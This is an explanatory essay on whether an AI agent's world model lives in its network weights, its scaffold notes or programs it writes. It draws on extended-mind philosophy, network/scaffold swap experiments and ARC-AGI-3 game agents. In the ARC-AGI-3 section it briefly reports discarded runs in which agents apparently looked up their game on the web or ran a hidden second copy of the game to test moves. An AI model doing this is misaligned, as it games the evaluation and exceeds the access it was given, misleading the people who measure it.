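The order makes no difference exactly when I(X; W) = I(X; W | M). This is true if the components hold unrelated facts, for example if the weights hold how customers respond to prices and the notes hold how many cans are left. It is also true of the notes system described earlier, whose weights have no information about the machine's probability, with or without the notes. But in real agents, the information in the weights and notes probably overlaps a good deal, because training data and notes often cover the same things. Real agents probably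 also have mild versions of the code. For example, a note such as "price it like the other cold drinks" is of little use without general knowledge about cold drinks.

We could get a single answer by averaging over the two orders, but this gives one half in both columns of the table. The average doesn't show that deleting the notes loses nothing when the fact is stored twice and everything when the notes are in code, which is the difference a developer would most want to know.

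A component can also contain information that the agent can't use. A log of a thousand button presses almost determines which type of machine it is, so it contains nearly the whole bit, even if the network can't count well enough to work out the answer. A component's share of the information is therefore different from its share of performance, which researchers measure by swapping one component for another. The calculation also needs a set of alternatives. If every machine in the world started 70% of the time, there would be no uncertainty to reduce, and W and M would both contain zero bits about X, however clearly the number appeared in them.

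### Otto's notebook

Philosophers were arguing about where to draw this kind of boundary long before language-model agents existed. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Clark and Chalmers ask where the mind stops and the rest of the world begins. One of their examples is the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. To see whether a shape will fit, a player can rotate it mentally, which takes about a second, or press a button to rotate it on the screen, which takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to select the button. Players often press the button just to find out whether the shape fits. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, the cognitive scientists who studied this, call it an epistemic action, an action that changes the world to make a mental task easier.

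Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the button does. Most people would count the implant's rotations as part of the player's thinking, and the only obvious difference from the button is its location. Clark and Chalmers conclude that if we would call a process cognitive inside the head, we should also call it cognitive outside. In their view, rearranging the tiles on a Scrabble rack to look for words is part of thought, not action. The same choice arises in deciding whether to treat opening a notes file as an internal step.

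Their best-known example concerns memory. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the museum, reads "53rd Street", and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she searched her memory. They think that crediting Otto only with the belief that the address was in his notebook would add a needless step to every explanation of what he does. They also describe a Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto but has "51st Street" in his notebook. He walks to 51st Street, so on their account the two men have different beliefs although nothing inside their heads differs. The edited note that makes the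 notes system switch at 10 instead of 14 is the same kind of case.

They don't think that every source of information is part of the mind. Otto's notebook has four features that make it count:

1. He rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant.
2. The information is directly available without difficulty.
3. He automatically endorses what he finds in it.
4. He consciously endorsed the information at some time in the past, and it is there because he did.

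Clark and Chalmers doubt the fourth criterion, since people may be able to acquire beliefs without ever consciously endorsing them. They think the internet would usually fail several of the criteria.

By these standards, a rule file that the scaffold loads before every call is a good candidate for part of the agent if the network follows it automatically. A file that the agent sometimes fails to open is a weaker candidate, and a web search is weaker still. The fourth condition would exclude a note that someone else had slipped into the folder. The conditions also give a reason not to count the live connection to the machine as part of the agent, at least if the agent uses it only occasionally. But the conditions can be met to different degrees, so they can't provide a sharp boundary.

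One objection is that true cognitive resources are the ones a person always has, whatever the surroundings. Clark and Chalmers have some sympathy with this and accept that the brain is worth studying by itself. They answer that reliable access is what matters, and that people can also temporarily lose access to the brain's own capacities, for example through sleep or drink. An engineer who always carries a slide rule may have reliable enough access to it.

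Adams and Aizawa raise a deeper objection in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*. They argue that one thing can be closely connected to another without being part of it. The nerve cells that make a muscle contract, for example, are connected to the muscle but are not part of it. Adams and Aizawa call overlooking this distinction the coupling-constitution fallacy. They illustrate it with an opening joke, in which Clark explains that a pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to the mathematician. However reliably Otto uses his notebook, they argue, this can't by itself make the notebook part of his memory.

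Adams and Aizawa say that we need a theory of what makes a process cognitive to decide what is part of a mind. They propose that a cognitive process must involve "non-derived" content, meaning content that doesn't depend on a convention. A thought about a tree has such content, but the words in a notebook and the red of a stop sign mean something only because people have agreed on it. Clark objected that people can think by picturing overlapping circles that stand for sets, and that the meaning of these circles is conventional. Adams and Aizawa reply that the convention explains how people came to have such images, just as the invention of the car explains how people came to have mental images of cars. They say it doesn't follow that the images have their meaning by convention. They also argue that brains process information differently from the devices people use, but they present this as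 a conclusion from current evidence that could turn out to be wrong. They admit that cognitive psychology has no well-established account of what is cognitive.

The joke about the pencil is slightly unfair, because Clark and Chalmers claim that Otto and his notebook together form a single cognitive system, which doesn't require the notebook to believe anything. Clark answered the charge of fallacy in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, and Piredda's *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy* (2017) also defends the extended mind against it. But Adams and Aizawa are right that a reliable connection to a system is not enough to make something part of it.

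The theorem applies whether or not the notes file is part of a mind. The policy is a function of the file either way, so the observer still gets 0.70 from the notes system. Zhou and colleagues cite Clark and Chalmers in support of treating the boundary as a design choice, but they too decline to commit to the stronger claims about what minds are.

### The man who memorizes the rule book

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) asked a different question about whole systems, whether they understand anything. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese in a room with a rule book for manipulating Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man follows the rules and passes back answers that look like a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand them. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding.

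The systems reply, as Searle called it, holds that the man is only one component, and that the whole system of man, rule book and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rule book and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply can respond that memorizing the rules might create a second system in his brain, whose understanding he couldn't report in English.

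Memorizing the rule book is like moving 0.7 from the notes file into the weights: it changes where the information is stored but not the behaviour. Searle, like Clark and Chalmers, holds in effect that such a move shouldn't matter much, but they draw very different conclusions. Clark and Chalmers think that information outside the head can be a belief if the same information inside would be one, whereas Searle thinks that if the rules don't produce understanding inside the head, they didn't produce it outside either.

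Someone who accepts Searle's argument can still accept the theorem. A world model in the theorem's sense is an approximation of some probabilities, and a room full of rule books could encode one without anyone in the room understanding what the probabilities meant. Richens and colleagues say that their result doesn't support deeper claims about what the agent knows.

### Using the world as its own model

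The roboticist Rodney Brooks questioned whether an agent needs to store a model at all. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) describes mobile robots that operated unsupervised in ordinary offices with no central model of the office. Each robot consisted of several activity-producing parts that worked in parallel, each connected directly to the world through sensing and action. Brooks's slogan was to use the world as its own model. For example, a robot that keeps checking where the desk is doesn't need an internal map of the desk's location.

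Richens and colleagues present their theorem as evidence that this approach can't avoid models altogether. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, however, because the goals in the proof require the agent to bet as its first action, before it can test the machine. If the agent could press the button 100 times before choosing between *a* and *b*, it would typically estimate the machine's probability to within about 0.05. For most values of k it could then choose well, even if it started with no information about the machine. Richens and colleagues have this kind of constraint in mind when they discuss animals, which may have to succeed without repeated attempts because a failure could kill them.

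A language-model agent can often do as Brooks recommends. The coding agent that added a diagram to README.md didn't need to store the file's contents, because it could print the file whenever it needed them. It can also find out whether a change to a program works by running the program. But it can rely on trying an action to learn its effects only if it can undo the action. An agent that is about to delete a customer's only database has to predict the result using its weights, its notes, a simulator or information it can look up first.

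## Experiments that swap networks and scaffolds

Querying a whole system can't show which of its components the world model is in. Swap experiments look more promising. If an agent does much worse with a different network in the same scaffold, the original network's weights must have contributed something to its success. Several groups have run many networks in many scaffolds and calculated what share of the variation in scores comes from each. A result such as "81% network" means that 81% of the variation in scores comes from differences between networks, not that 81% of the world model is in the weights.

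### Dividing up a grid of scores

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, ran five networks in four scaffolds on 63 hard command-line tasks from the Terminal-Bench 4 benchmark. Here are the numbers of tasks that two of the networks solved in two of the scaffolds.

| | OpenHands | Pi | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36 | 19 | 27.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 | 38 | 34.5 |
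| Average | 33.5 | 28.5 | 31 |

Claude is the better network in OpenHands and GPT is much the better one in Pi. To divide up the variation, we write the score of network m in scaffold s as

y(m, s) = μ + α(m) + β(s) + γ(m, s).

The overall average, μ, is 31. The network effect α is −3.5 for Claude and +3.5 for GPT, and the scaffold effect β is +2.5 for OpenHands and −2.5 for Pi. The pairing effect γ is the remainder. Without it, Claude in OpenHands would score 31 − 3.5 + 2.5 = 30. The actual score is 36, so γ is +6 there, and its magnitude is also 6 in the other three cells. The average squares of the network, scaffold and pairing effects are 12.25, 6.25 and 36, which add up to the variance of the four scores, 54.5. The network accounts for 22% of that variance, the scaffold for 11% and the pairing for 66%. With only one run per cell, the pairing effect also includes luck, which researchers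 can separate out only by repeating the runs.

The same calculation on all twenty of Li and colleagues' Terminal-Bench scores gives 88% for the network, 2% for the scaffold and 10% for the pairing. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved at most six tasks in any of the four scaffolds, so including it makes the differences between networks much larger. Whether Claude or GPT scores higher still depends on the scaffold, but this now accounts for only a small part of the total.

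### Comparisons in which the network matters most

In *Model or Scaffold?*, Bulut (2026) applied a related method to public results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. An agent solves an issue if its changes to the code make hidden tests pass. In Bulut's statistical model, the log-odds that an agent solves an issue equal the agent's ability minus the issue's difficulty. The agent's ability is the sum of a network part, a scaffold part and a part specific to the pair.

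Developers choose which combinations to submit to this leaderboard, and 93 of its 111 networks appear in only one scaffold. When a network and a scaffold appear only together, the data can't separate their effects. The analysis of all 166 runs attributes 53% to the network, 38% to the scaffold and 9% to the pairing, but Bulut considers the scaffold's share hard to trust.

Bulut therefore repeated the analysis on the 35 runs in which every network appears in at least two scaffolds and every scaffold with at least two networks. This gives 81% for the network (interval 54% to 93%), 14% for the scaffold (2% to 39%) and 5% for the pairing (2% to 14%). The intervals are wide because the subset has only ten networks and ten scaffolds. A refit on the 109 runs with a single disclosed network gives 68%, 24% and 7%. The network probably has the largest share on this benchmark, but 81% is only a rough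 estimate. The evidence is firmer for Terminal-Bench 2.0, where many more networks appear in several scaffolds. The shares there are 88%, 8% and 4%, with an interval of 82% to 93% for the network.

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran three open-weight networks in three scaffolds on 642 software tasks. The task accounts for 31.7% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded, the network for 2.65%, the scaffold for 0.29%, and the pairing of network and scaffold for 0.36%. None of these factors explains the other 65%, which is variation between attempts.

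These numbers differ greatly from Bulut's, mainly because Dan and colleagues include the effects of tasks and luck in the total. The network accounts for 80% of the 3.3% that is due to the network, the scaffold or their pairing. Two of the networks, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, scored within two points of their best result in every scaffold. Inkling varied more, solving 91.6% of the tasks in one scaffold and 84.1% in another.

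### Large gaps for the same network

Other comparisons seem to show that scaffolds matter a lot. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 agent runs with nine networks on nine benchmarks, several of which were run with both a specialized scaffold and a general-purpose one. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) quotes its results for a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 with medium reasoning effort solved 46% of the tasks in the specialized scaffold and 12% in the general-purpose one. For o4-mini, the gap was nearly 48 percentage points.

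Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five networks in three scaffolds on questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 points between its best and worst scaffolds, while GPT-5.5's differed by only 6. The 28-point gap excludes runs spoiled by a software defect, and it shrinks to 14 if those runs count as failures. The baseline scaffold also had different tools, including a web browser in place of a search tool, so some of the gap may come from the tools rather than from how the scaffold organized the work. Starace had predicted that more capable networks would depend less on the scaffold, but the results didn't support this.

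The customer-service benchmark τ-bench comes with four scaffolds. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, ran three networks in all of them. Changing the scaffold moved the same network's score by up to 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1 and changed how the networks ranked. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one scaffold and came last in another. The scaffold accounted for 2.9% of the variation in individual results and the network for 0.8%. But they ran only 15 tasks per combination, so a difference of 0.267 is four tasks, and the differences due to chance were about as large.

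*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) is the best-controlled of these comparisons. It tested five open-weight networks in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, with three runs of each task. Averaged over four kinds of task, the network accounts for 58% of the variation, the scaffold for 12%, the particular pairing of the two for 12%, and differences between repeated runs for 18%. When the agent has to find a fact in a patient history too long for the context, the scaffold's share rises to 25% and the pairing's to 15%.

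In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) used data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard to test whether different scaffolds rank networks in the same order. Their measure is near 1 if two scaffolds would usually rank the networks similarly on the same tasks, and near 0 if the rankings are mostly unrelated. It ranges from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, a test of using websites, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents reproduce the computations in research papers. Each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, so the intervals around these estimates are wide, from almost 0 to 0.58 for Online-Mind2Web and from 0.63 to 0.95 for CORE-Bench Hard. Hardy and colleagues also found that a scaffold can change which tasks an agent solves without changing how many.

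### Why the results differ

Most of the disagreement comes from which networks and scaffolds the researchers chose. Zhang, Xu and colleagues picked three networks with similar scores on a coding leaderboard and designed three scaffolds to differ greatly. The plainest scaffold had no way to recover from errors, while the most elaborate checked every step and could return to an earlier state. Applying the formula above to their nine average scores gives 3% for the network, 88% for the scaffold and 9% for the pairing, almost the reverse of Li and colleagues' full-grid result. Zhang, Xu and colleagues restrict their claim to long tasks and networks of comparable ability.

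The table leaves out variation between tasks and between repeated runs wherever a study separates it. Some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Comparison | Network | Scaffold | Pairing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Li and colleagues, two networks, two scaffolds | 22% | 11% | 66% |
| Li and colleagues, five networks, four scaffolds | 88% | 2% | 10% |
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues, similar networks, very different scaffolds | 3% | 88% | 9% |
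| Bulut, SWE-bench Verified, 35 runs | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Bulut, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Dan and colleagues, SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 80% | 9% | 11% |
| Wang and colleagues, medical tasks | 71% | 15% | 15% |

Scaffolds can also make a large difference to success rates while accounting for a small share of the variance, because variance is calculated from squared effects. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the standard deviation of Bulut's network effects is about 1.55 in log-odds, and that of the scaffold effects is about 0.47. If an average agent solves a task half the time, replacing its network with one that is a standard deviation better raises the chance of success to 82%. Replacing its scaffold with one that is a standard deviation better raises it to 62%. Scaffolds account for only 8% of the variance, but most developers would be very pleased with a gain of 12 points. On the same benchmark,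 GPT-5 scored 33.9% in one scaffold and 49.6% in another, according to the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026).

The choice of tasks also affects how much difference a swap can make. In Dan and colleagues' scaffold experiment, every combination of network and scaffold solved between 84% and 98% of the tasks, so neither component could make much difference. Scaffolds also differ in how much of the work they do. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues describe a benchmark in which agents collect trade records from an unreliable service. The original scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results. A script without a language model scored 96.8 out of 100, and two leading networks scored 97.5. When the researchers gave this work to the networks and compared the submitted records with the true ones, the average scores of eight networks ranged from 0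 to 0.974 out of 1.

Finally, any of the shares can include errors and luck. Bulut found two runs whose detailed results contradicted their reported scores. Including them would have increased the variance of the pairing effect more than fivefold. Even without them, repeated submissions with the same network and scaffold differed by more than measurement error, perhaps because the scaffold's version had changed. So only part of the 5% that Bulut attributes to the pairing comes from some networks suiting some scaffolds.

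### Why a share of performance is not a share of the world model

Suppose an agent has to run a vending machine that is unlike any other. One scaffold loads a file of correct notes describing how the machine responds to every action, and another scaffold has no notes. A capable network can use the notes to make good decisions, but a weak one can't understand them. The agent succeeds with probability 0.9 if it has both the capable network and the notes, and with probability 0.1 otherwise.

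| | Correct notes | No notes | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capable network | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Weak network | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The network effect is 0.2 in size, since 0.5 and 0.1 are both 0.2 away from the overall average of 0.3. The scaffold effect is 0.2 for the same reason. The pairing effect for the successful combination is 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.2, and it has the same size in the other cells. The network, the scaffold and the pairing so each account for exactly one third of the variation. But every fact about this machine is in the notes, so the network's third reflects its ability to use them.

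Now suppose that both scaffolds load the same correct notes. The capable network succeeds with probability 0.9 in either scaffold, and the weak one with probability 0.1. The network's share is 100% and the scaffold's is zero. The notes are still as necessary as before, because without them the capable network would fall to 0.1 too, but they can't explain differences between cells because they are the same in every cell. If the researchers instead tested only capable networks, some with notes and some without, the scaffold's share would be 100%.

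The same four scores can also arise when all the facts are in the weights. Suppose the capable network learned all about the machine from logs in its training data, and neither scaffold has notes. One scaffold carries out the network's commands correctly, while the other often ends the run because of a formatting error. The weak network knows nothing about the machine, so it usually fails in both. The success rates could again be 0.9 in one cell and 0.1 in the other three, which gives equal thirds.

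This problem differs from the one with information shares, which can depend on the order in which we count the components. Here it is clear where the facts are, but the variation in scores still doesn't reveal it.

Wang and colleagues' patient histories are close to a real case of identical notes. The facts about each patient are in files that every scaffold makes available, and the network can't have learned them in training if the patient's history is new to it. Nevertheless, the published figures imply that the network accounts for nearly half of the variation on these tasks. (The questions ask for facts such as a dose or a diagnosis, not for the effects of actions, but the arithmetic is the same.)

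Differences between scaffolds also often have little to do with knowledge. Wang and colleagues measured how often each scaffold produced an answer and how good its answers were, using the patient histories and a set of clinical calculations. The scaffolds usually differed more in how often they answered than in how good their answers were. For eight of the ten combinations of network and task type, average scores on the questions that every scaffold answered differed by only 0.02 to 0.06, while answer rates differed by as much as 0.54.

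In one example from Li and colleagues, Kimi K3 finished designing a solution to a programming task in OpenHands, but then sent the same malformed editing command four times. OpenHands stops a run after repeated identical errors, so it ended this one before the agent had written any code. The same design passed in two other scaffolds. The low score in OpenHands therefore doesn't measure whether Kimi understood the program.

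### The case for the weights

These experiments still provide some evidence about the weights. The scaffolds in the coding comparisons mostly didn't contain stored facts about the tasks. Li and colleagues added no memory or instructions beyond each scaffold's defaults, and Dan and colleagues blocked access to the web while the agents worked. When one network in such a scaffold does much better than another, the difference has to come from the network. To fix a program without trying every possible change, an agent has to anticipate what some changes will do. The better networks plausibly score higher because they have learned more about how programs behave.

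The advantages of a network also carry over to other scaffolds. For 25 networks on Terminal-Bench 2.0, Bulut estimated each network's effect using all scaffolds except Terminus 2. These estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the networks' ability in Terminus 2. Bulut could also predict the score of a new pairing to within about four points on average, if the network and the scaffold had each appeared in other runs.

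But one network can outperform another without having a better world model, because it formats its commands correctly, reads error messages carefully or keeps checking its work. In Dan and colleagues' data, running tests after the last edit roughly doubled the odds of success for all three networks. An agent that runs the tests doesn't have to predict their results, so it can succeed even with a poor model of the program.

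Every agent can read the program's files, so the facts about each program are also the same in every scaffold, like the identical notes in the vending example. Agents may therefore need these files even though the scaffold share is 0.3%, and a large network share doesn't show that the network knew the program before reading them.

Benchmark designers have a good reason to exclude scaffolds that contain knowledge about the tasks. Kapoor and colleagues discarded the results of a customer-service scaffold that put worked examples in the context, because they found that test data had leaked into it. This was right for a fair test of agents, but a company that deploys an agent wants it to have notes about the company's customers and software. Comparisons of scaffolds without such notes can't show how much of a deployed agent's world model the notes would contain.

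Bulut, and Dan and colleagues, both acknowledge that the networks may have seen the programs in public benchmarks, and even the solutions, during training. Success would then show that the weights contain something about those programs, but it would be poor evidence that they contain a model of an unfamiliar one. Bulut also points out that developers choose networks and scaffolds together, so the leaderboard data are observational and even the effects on performance may not be causal. Controlled grids like those of Li and colleagues and Wang and colleagues avoid that problem. But they still measure only how success changes when a component is swapped, and that change could come from a difference in knowledge, in skill at using knowledge or in the handling of malformed commands.

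## Experiments in which the agent writes its own model of an unfamiliar game

When one network outperforms another in the same scaffold, it may contain more knowledge of the environment, or it may be better at using what it finds there. Researchers can reduce this ambiguity by giving the agent an unfamiliar environment and asking it to write the rules as a program. They can then read the program, run it, and compare its predictions with what the environment does.

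Most of this work uses ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games that the ARC Prize Foundation introduced in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each game shows a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and accepts up to seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo and a click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to make each game unlike the others and unlike existing games. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, people could solve all the games, while the best network scored 0.5%.

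The score depends on how many levels the agent completes and how many actions it takes. For each completed level, the score is the number of actions a human tester needed divided by the number the agent needed, squared. An agent that takes 20 actions where a person takes 10 gets 25% for that level, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. Only moves in the game count as actions. The scoring treats reasoning, reading notes and running programs as steps inside the agent, so they don't lower the score.

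*Memento 3* (2026), which describes one agent for these games, models a level as

s(t+1) = T(s(t), a(t)), o(t) = ρ(s(t)),

where s is the state, a the action, and o the frame that the player sees. The rules contain no chance, so every transition probability is 0 or 1, and a world model is an approximation of the function T. The frame may not show the whole state. In the last level of one game, for example, the player sees only the area nearby.

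Since the rules of a new game can't be in the weights when play begins, whatever the agent learns about them has to be in its context or its files. This holds only if the game is new to the network, but anyone can play 25 of the games online, so later networks may have been trained on them. The foundation keeps another 110 private.

A high score doesn't show that an agent has a world model. The foundation released a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying moves that people made, which requires no predictions. The theorem doesn't apply here, because it assumes an agent that is competent at many goals in the same environment, and each level has only one goal. The models that agents write are better evidence.

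### One cycle of play

Language models were writing programs of this kind before ARC-AGI-3 existed. WorldCoder, a 2024 system, builds a Python model of an environment by interacting with it, revises the model when it conflicts with what happens, and uses it to plan. Code World Models, from the same year, uses language models and tree search to generate and repair Python programs that predict an environment's behaviour.

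In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (2026) used an agent built on Codex that writes its own model of each ARC-AGI-3 game. The scaffold gives the agent templates for three Python files: one for the transition rules, one for reconstructing the state and drawing the frame, and one for planning. The templates contain nothing about any particular game.

Suppose that the player carries an orange key through a maze, and that an odd-looking tile lies on the way to the exit. One cycle might go as follows:

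1. The agent presses each key a few times, and the scaffold saves every frame.
2. The agent writes transition rules that account for those frames, for example that a certain key moves the player one step left unless there is a wall.
3. A verifier program replays all the recorded moves through these rules. It compares each predicted frame with the recorded one, cell by cell, and the agent revises the rules until they match.
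4. The planner searches for a sequence of moves that completes the level according to the rules. This uses no actions in the real game.
5. An executor makes these moves in the real game one at a time, and checks the prediction after each. When the player steps on the tile, the program predicts that the key will stay orange, but it turns blue. The executor stops.
6. The agent adds a rule about the tile, runs the verifier on the whole record again, and makes a new plan.

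The scaffold also sometimes prompts the agent to simplify its program, for instance by replacing a rule about the tile in row 12 with a rule about all tiles of that kind. A simpler rule is more likely to hold on the next level. The incident with the key is real, but it happened to a similar agent. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which used one of the public games.

Rodionov's agent completed 15 of the 25 public games with GPT-5.5 and scored 58.12%. With GPT-5.4 it completed 8 and scored 41.29%.

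Rodionov also had to discard some earlier runs. One agent had apparently looked up a public record of its game on the web. Another seems to have started a second copy of the game and tried out moves there, where they didn't count. An agent that can test moves in the game itself doesn't need a model of it, and the same is true of the vending agent with a live connection to the real machine.

### Does the model have to be a program?

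The May agent combined several ideas, so its results didn't show which of them mattered. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, therefore compared four variants:

- **Text only.** The agent has to keep a written description of how the game works.
- **Executable.** It also has to maintain a program that simulates the game, and planning code, in whatever form it likes.
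- **Simplification.** The scaffold also asks it repeatedly to simplify the program.
- **Replay checks.** The program must also reproduce every recorded frame exactly. The agent gets fixed templates and verifier programs for this.

Each variant played the 25 public games once with each combination of two networks and two reasoning-effort settings, for 400 playthroughs in total. The table gives average scores in percent. The last column compares the cost of the replay variant with that of the text-only variant, measured in tokens weighted by price.

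| Network and effort | Text only | Executable | Simplification | Replay checks | Cost of replay checks relative to text only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.16 | 33.54 | 30.60 | 39.16 | 1.8 times |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.67 | 44.72 | 53.10 | 53.72 | 2.1 times |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.85 | 51.16 | 58.35 | 65.64 | 3.2 times |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.51 | 69.70 | 73.09 | 74.78 | 3.3 times |

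Requiring a program changed the score by −0.62, +4.05, −7.69 and −2.81 points in the four settings. With GPT-5.5, the agent scored higher when it didn't have to maintain a simulator. Rodionov suggests that maintaining it took effort away from playing the game. Then asking the agent to simplify its program helped in every setting except the weakest, where repeated rewriting may have damaged models that the agent hadn't yet got right. The replay variant scored highest in all four settings, though sometimes by less than two points.

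The network and its effort setting mattered much more than the variant. The formula from the swap experiments attributes 92% of the variation in these sixteen scores to them, 5% to the variant and 3% to the pairing. As in those experiments, the percentages describe variation in scores, not how much of the world model each part holds. If the games were new to the networks, the agent had to learn every rule during play in all sixteen cells.

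In a follow-up with a newer network, GPT-5.6 Sol, the text-only variant scored 92.34% at extra-high effort and the replay variant scored 98.97%. At maximum effort, the scores were 95.97% and 98.77%, and both variants completed all 183 levels. The text-only agent used 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. An agent this capable therefore doesn't need instructions to write a simulator.

An agent that writes only text still has an external model, because a description in a file is as much outside the weights as a program is. This therefore doesn't show that the agent can do without one. With only text, though, the network has to work out the consequences of the rules itself, as in the earlier notes system, whereas the computer can do this by running a program.

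Even this difference is smaller than it sounds, because all four variants could write and run code and kept their conversation throughout a game. A text-only agent could therefore write a short simulation at any point. Strong networks write such simulations even when they aren't required to maintain a model. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize describes giving GPT-6 Astra a place to run code. In a maze with guards, the agent wrote one program for navigation, then others for combat and for moving patrols, and one to check its predictions against the game.

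The replay variant changed the templates, supporting programs and instructions together, so its lead may not come from the replay checks. Luck can also affect the scores a lot because there was only one playthrough per game. With GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort, the replay variant scored 4.76% on a game where the text-only variant scored 90.56%. That game alone lowered the replay variant's average score by 3.4 points, more than its final lead over the text-only variant.

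Zeng and colleagues got a clearer result in favour of programs. Their scaffold, Schema, lets the agent test its program against the record, use the program to search for plans, and stop a plan at the first wrong prediction. They ran Schema with Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten public games that take people the most actions.

| Version of Schema | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Full | 72.9% |
| Prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
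| No testing against the record | 62.3% |
| No search for plans | 59.2% |
| No check after each move | 52.4% |

On one level, in which the player fits pieces together by their connectors, the agent with a program needed 279 actions and the one with prose needed 1,219. But software can't replay moves through prose or search it for plans, so replacing the program with prose presumably disabled those functions too. The agent that kept its program but didn't check each move scored lower than the one with prose. A program seems to help mainly because software can test and search it, which would also explain why Rodionov found little benefit from merely requiring one.

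The scaffold can raise scores a lot even when it adds no facts about the game. With Claude Fable 5, Schema scored 99.2% on the 25 public games, while the same network scored 58.7% in the Claude Code scaffold, which also has files and can run programs. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%, but this comparison is probably less fair. The 30% matches the network's score in ARC Prize's *Results*, which come from private games, while *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) lists NVIDIA's 100% among results on the public games, which are easier.

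Some of what scaffolds add is simple control. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) tested an agent that was not required to keep a world model and ran unchanged in several kinds of environment. Even with GPT-5.6 Sol, it scored lower on ARC-AGI-3 than a text-only agent designed for these games, although the specialized agent had no extra information about the rules. When a script instead of the network decided when to restart a failed level, the general agent made up 34% to 60% of the difference. The agent already had the instructions for restarting, so the script only made sure that it followed them.

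### Whether the author of the program already had the model

Whether the model was already in the network before the network wrote the program depends on which part of the program's content we consider. Nothing else in the system could have written the program, but its content came from observations of the game.

In each of Rodionov's studies, the network started every game with the same weights and a clean workspace, and it wrote different programs for different games. The differences between the programs must therefore have come from the frames, apart from the effects of randomness in the network's output.

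Information theory makes this more precise. Let G be the rules of the game, W the weights, D the record of moves and frames, and M the program. Once the weights are fixed, the program depends on the rules only through the record, so

I(G; M | W) ≤ I(G; D | W).

The network can't add information about the rules beyond what it already had or got from playing. If the game is new, so that I(G; W) = 0, all the information about G in the finished program came from the record.

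A defender of the argument can question whether the games were new to the networks. A network that had seen all 25 public games in training would also write 25 different programs, using the frames only to identify which game to recall. Rodionov hid the games' names and blocked web access, but a network could still recognize a game by its appearance. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were both released after the games, so the games could have been in their training data.

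Results on unpublished games are therefore more convincing. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent for a competition that uses undisclosed games and allows no internet access. The agent uses short bursts of actions to test ideas about a game, and saves confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts in files. It scored 75.56%. Its weights were not trained on the test games, so it must have learned a good deal about them while playing.

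A better defence of the argument is that the record never determines the whole program. Zeng and colleagues describe a level in which the player runs on limited energy and can refuel at certain stations. After one visit to a station, the record is equally consistent with two rules:

- a station works every time;
- a station works only once.

The rules make the same predictions about every move so far, so replaying those moves can't show which rule is right. One version of the agent assumed that stations worked every time, so it went back to a used station and ran out of energy. That assumption wasn't in the frames, so it must have come from the network.

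*Memento 3* makes the same point in terms of probability. The record rules out the models it contradicts and leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged. If the network initially assigns reusable stations three times the probability of single-use ones, the ratio is still three to one after the first visit, which is consistent with both. The second visit rules one of them out.

The program's predictions about moves the agent has already made come from the record, but its predictions about untried moves also depend on the network's general knowledge of games. Planning requires predictions about untried moves, so a program that only reproduced the record would be useless for choosing the next move, even if it reproduced the record perfectly. The weights therefore contribute substantially to the program's predictions, which probably explains much of why better networks need fewer actions.

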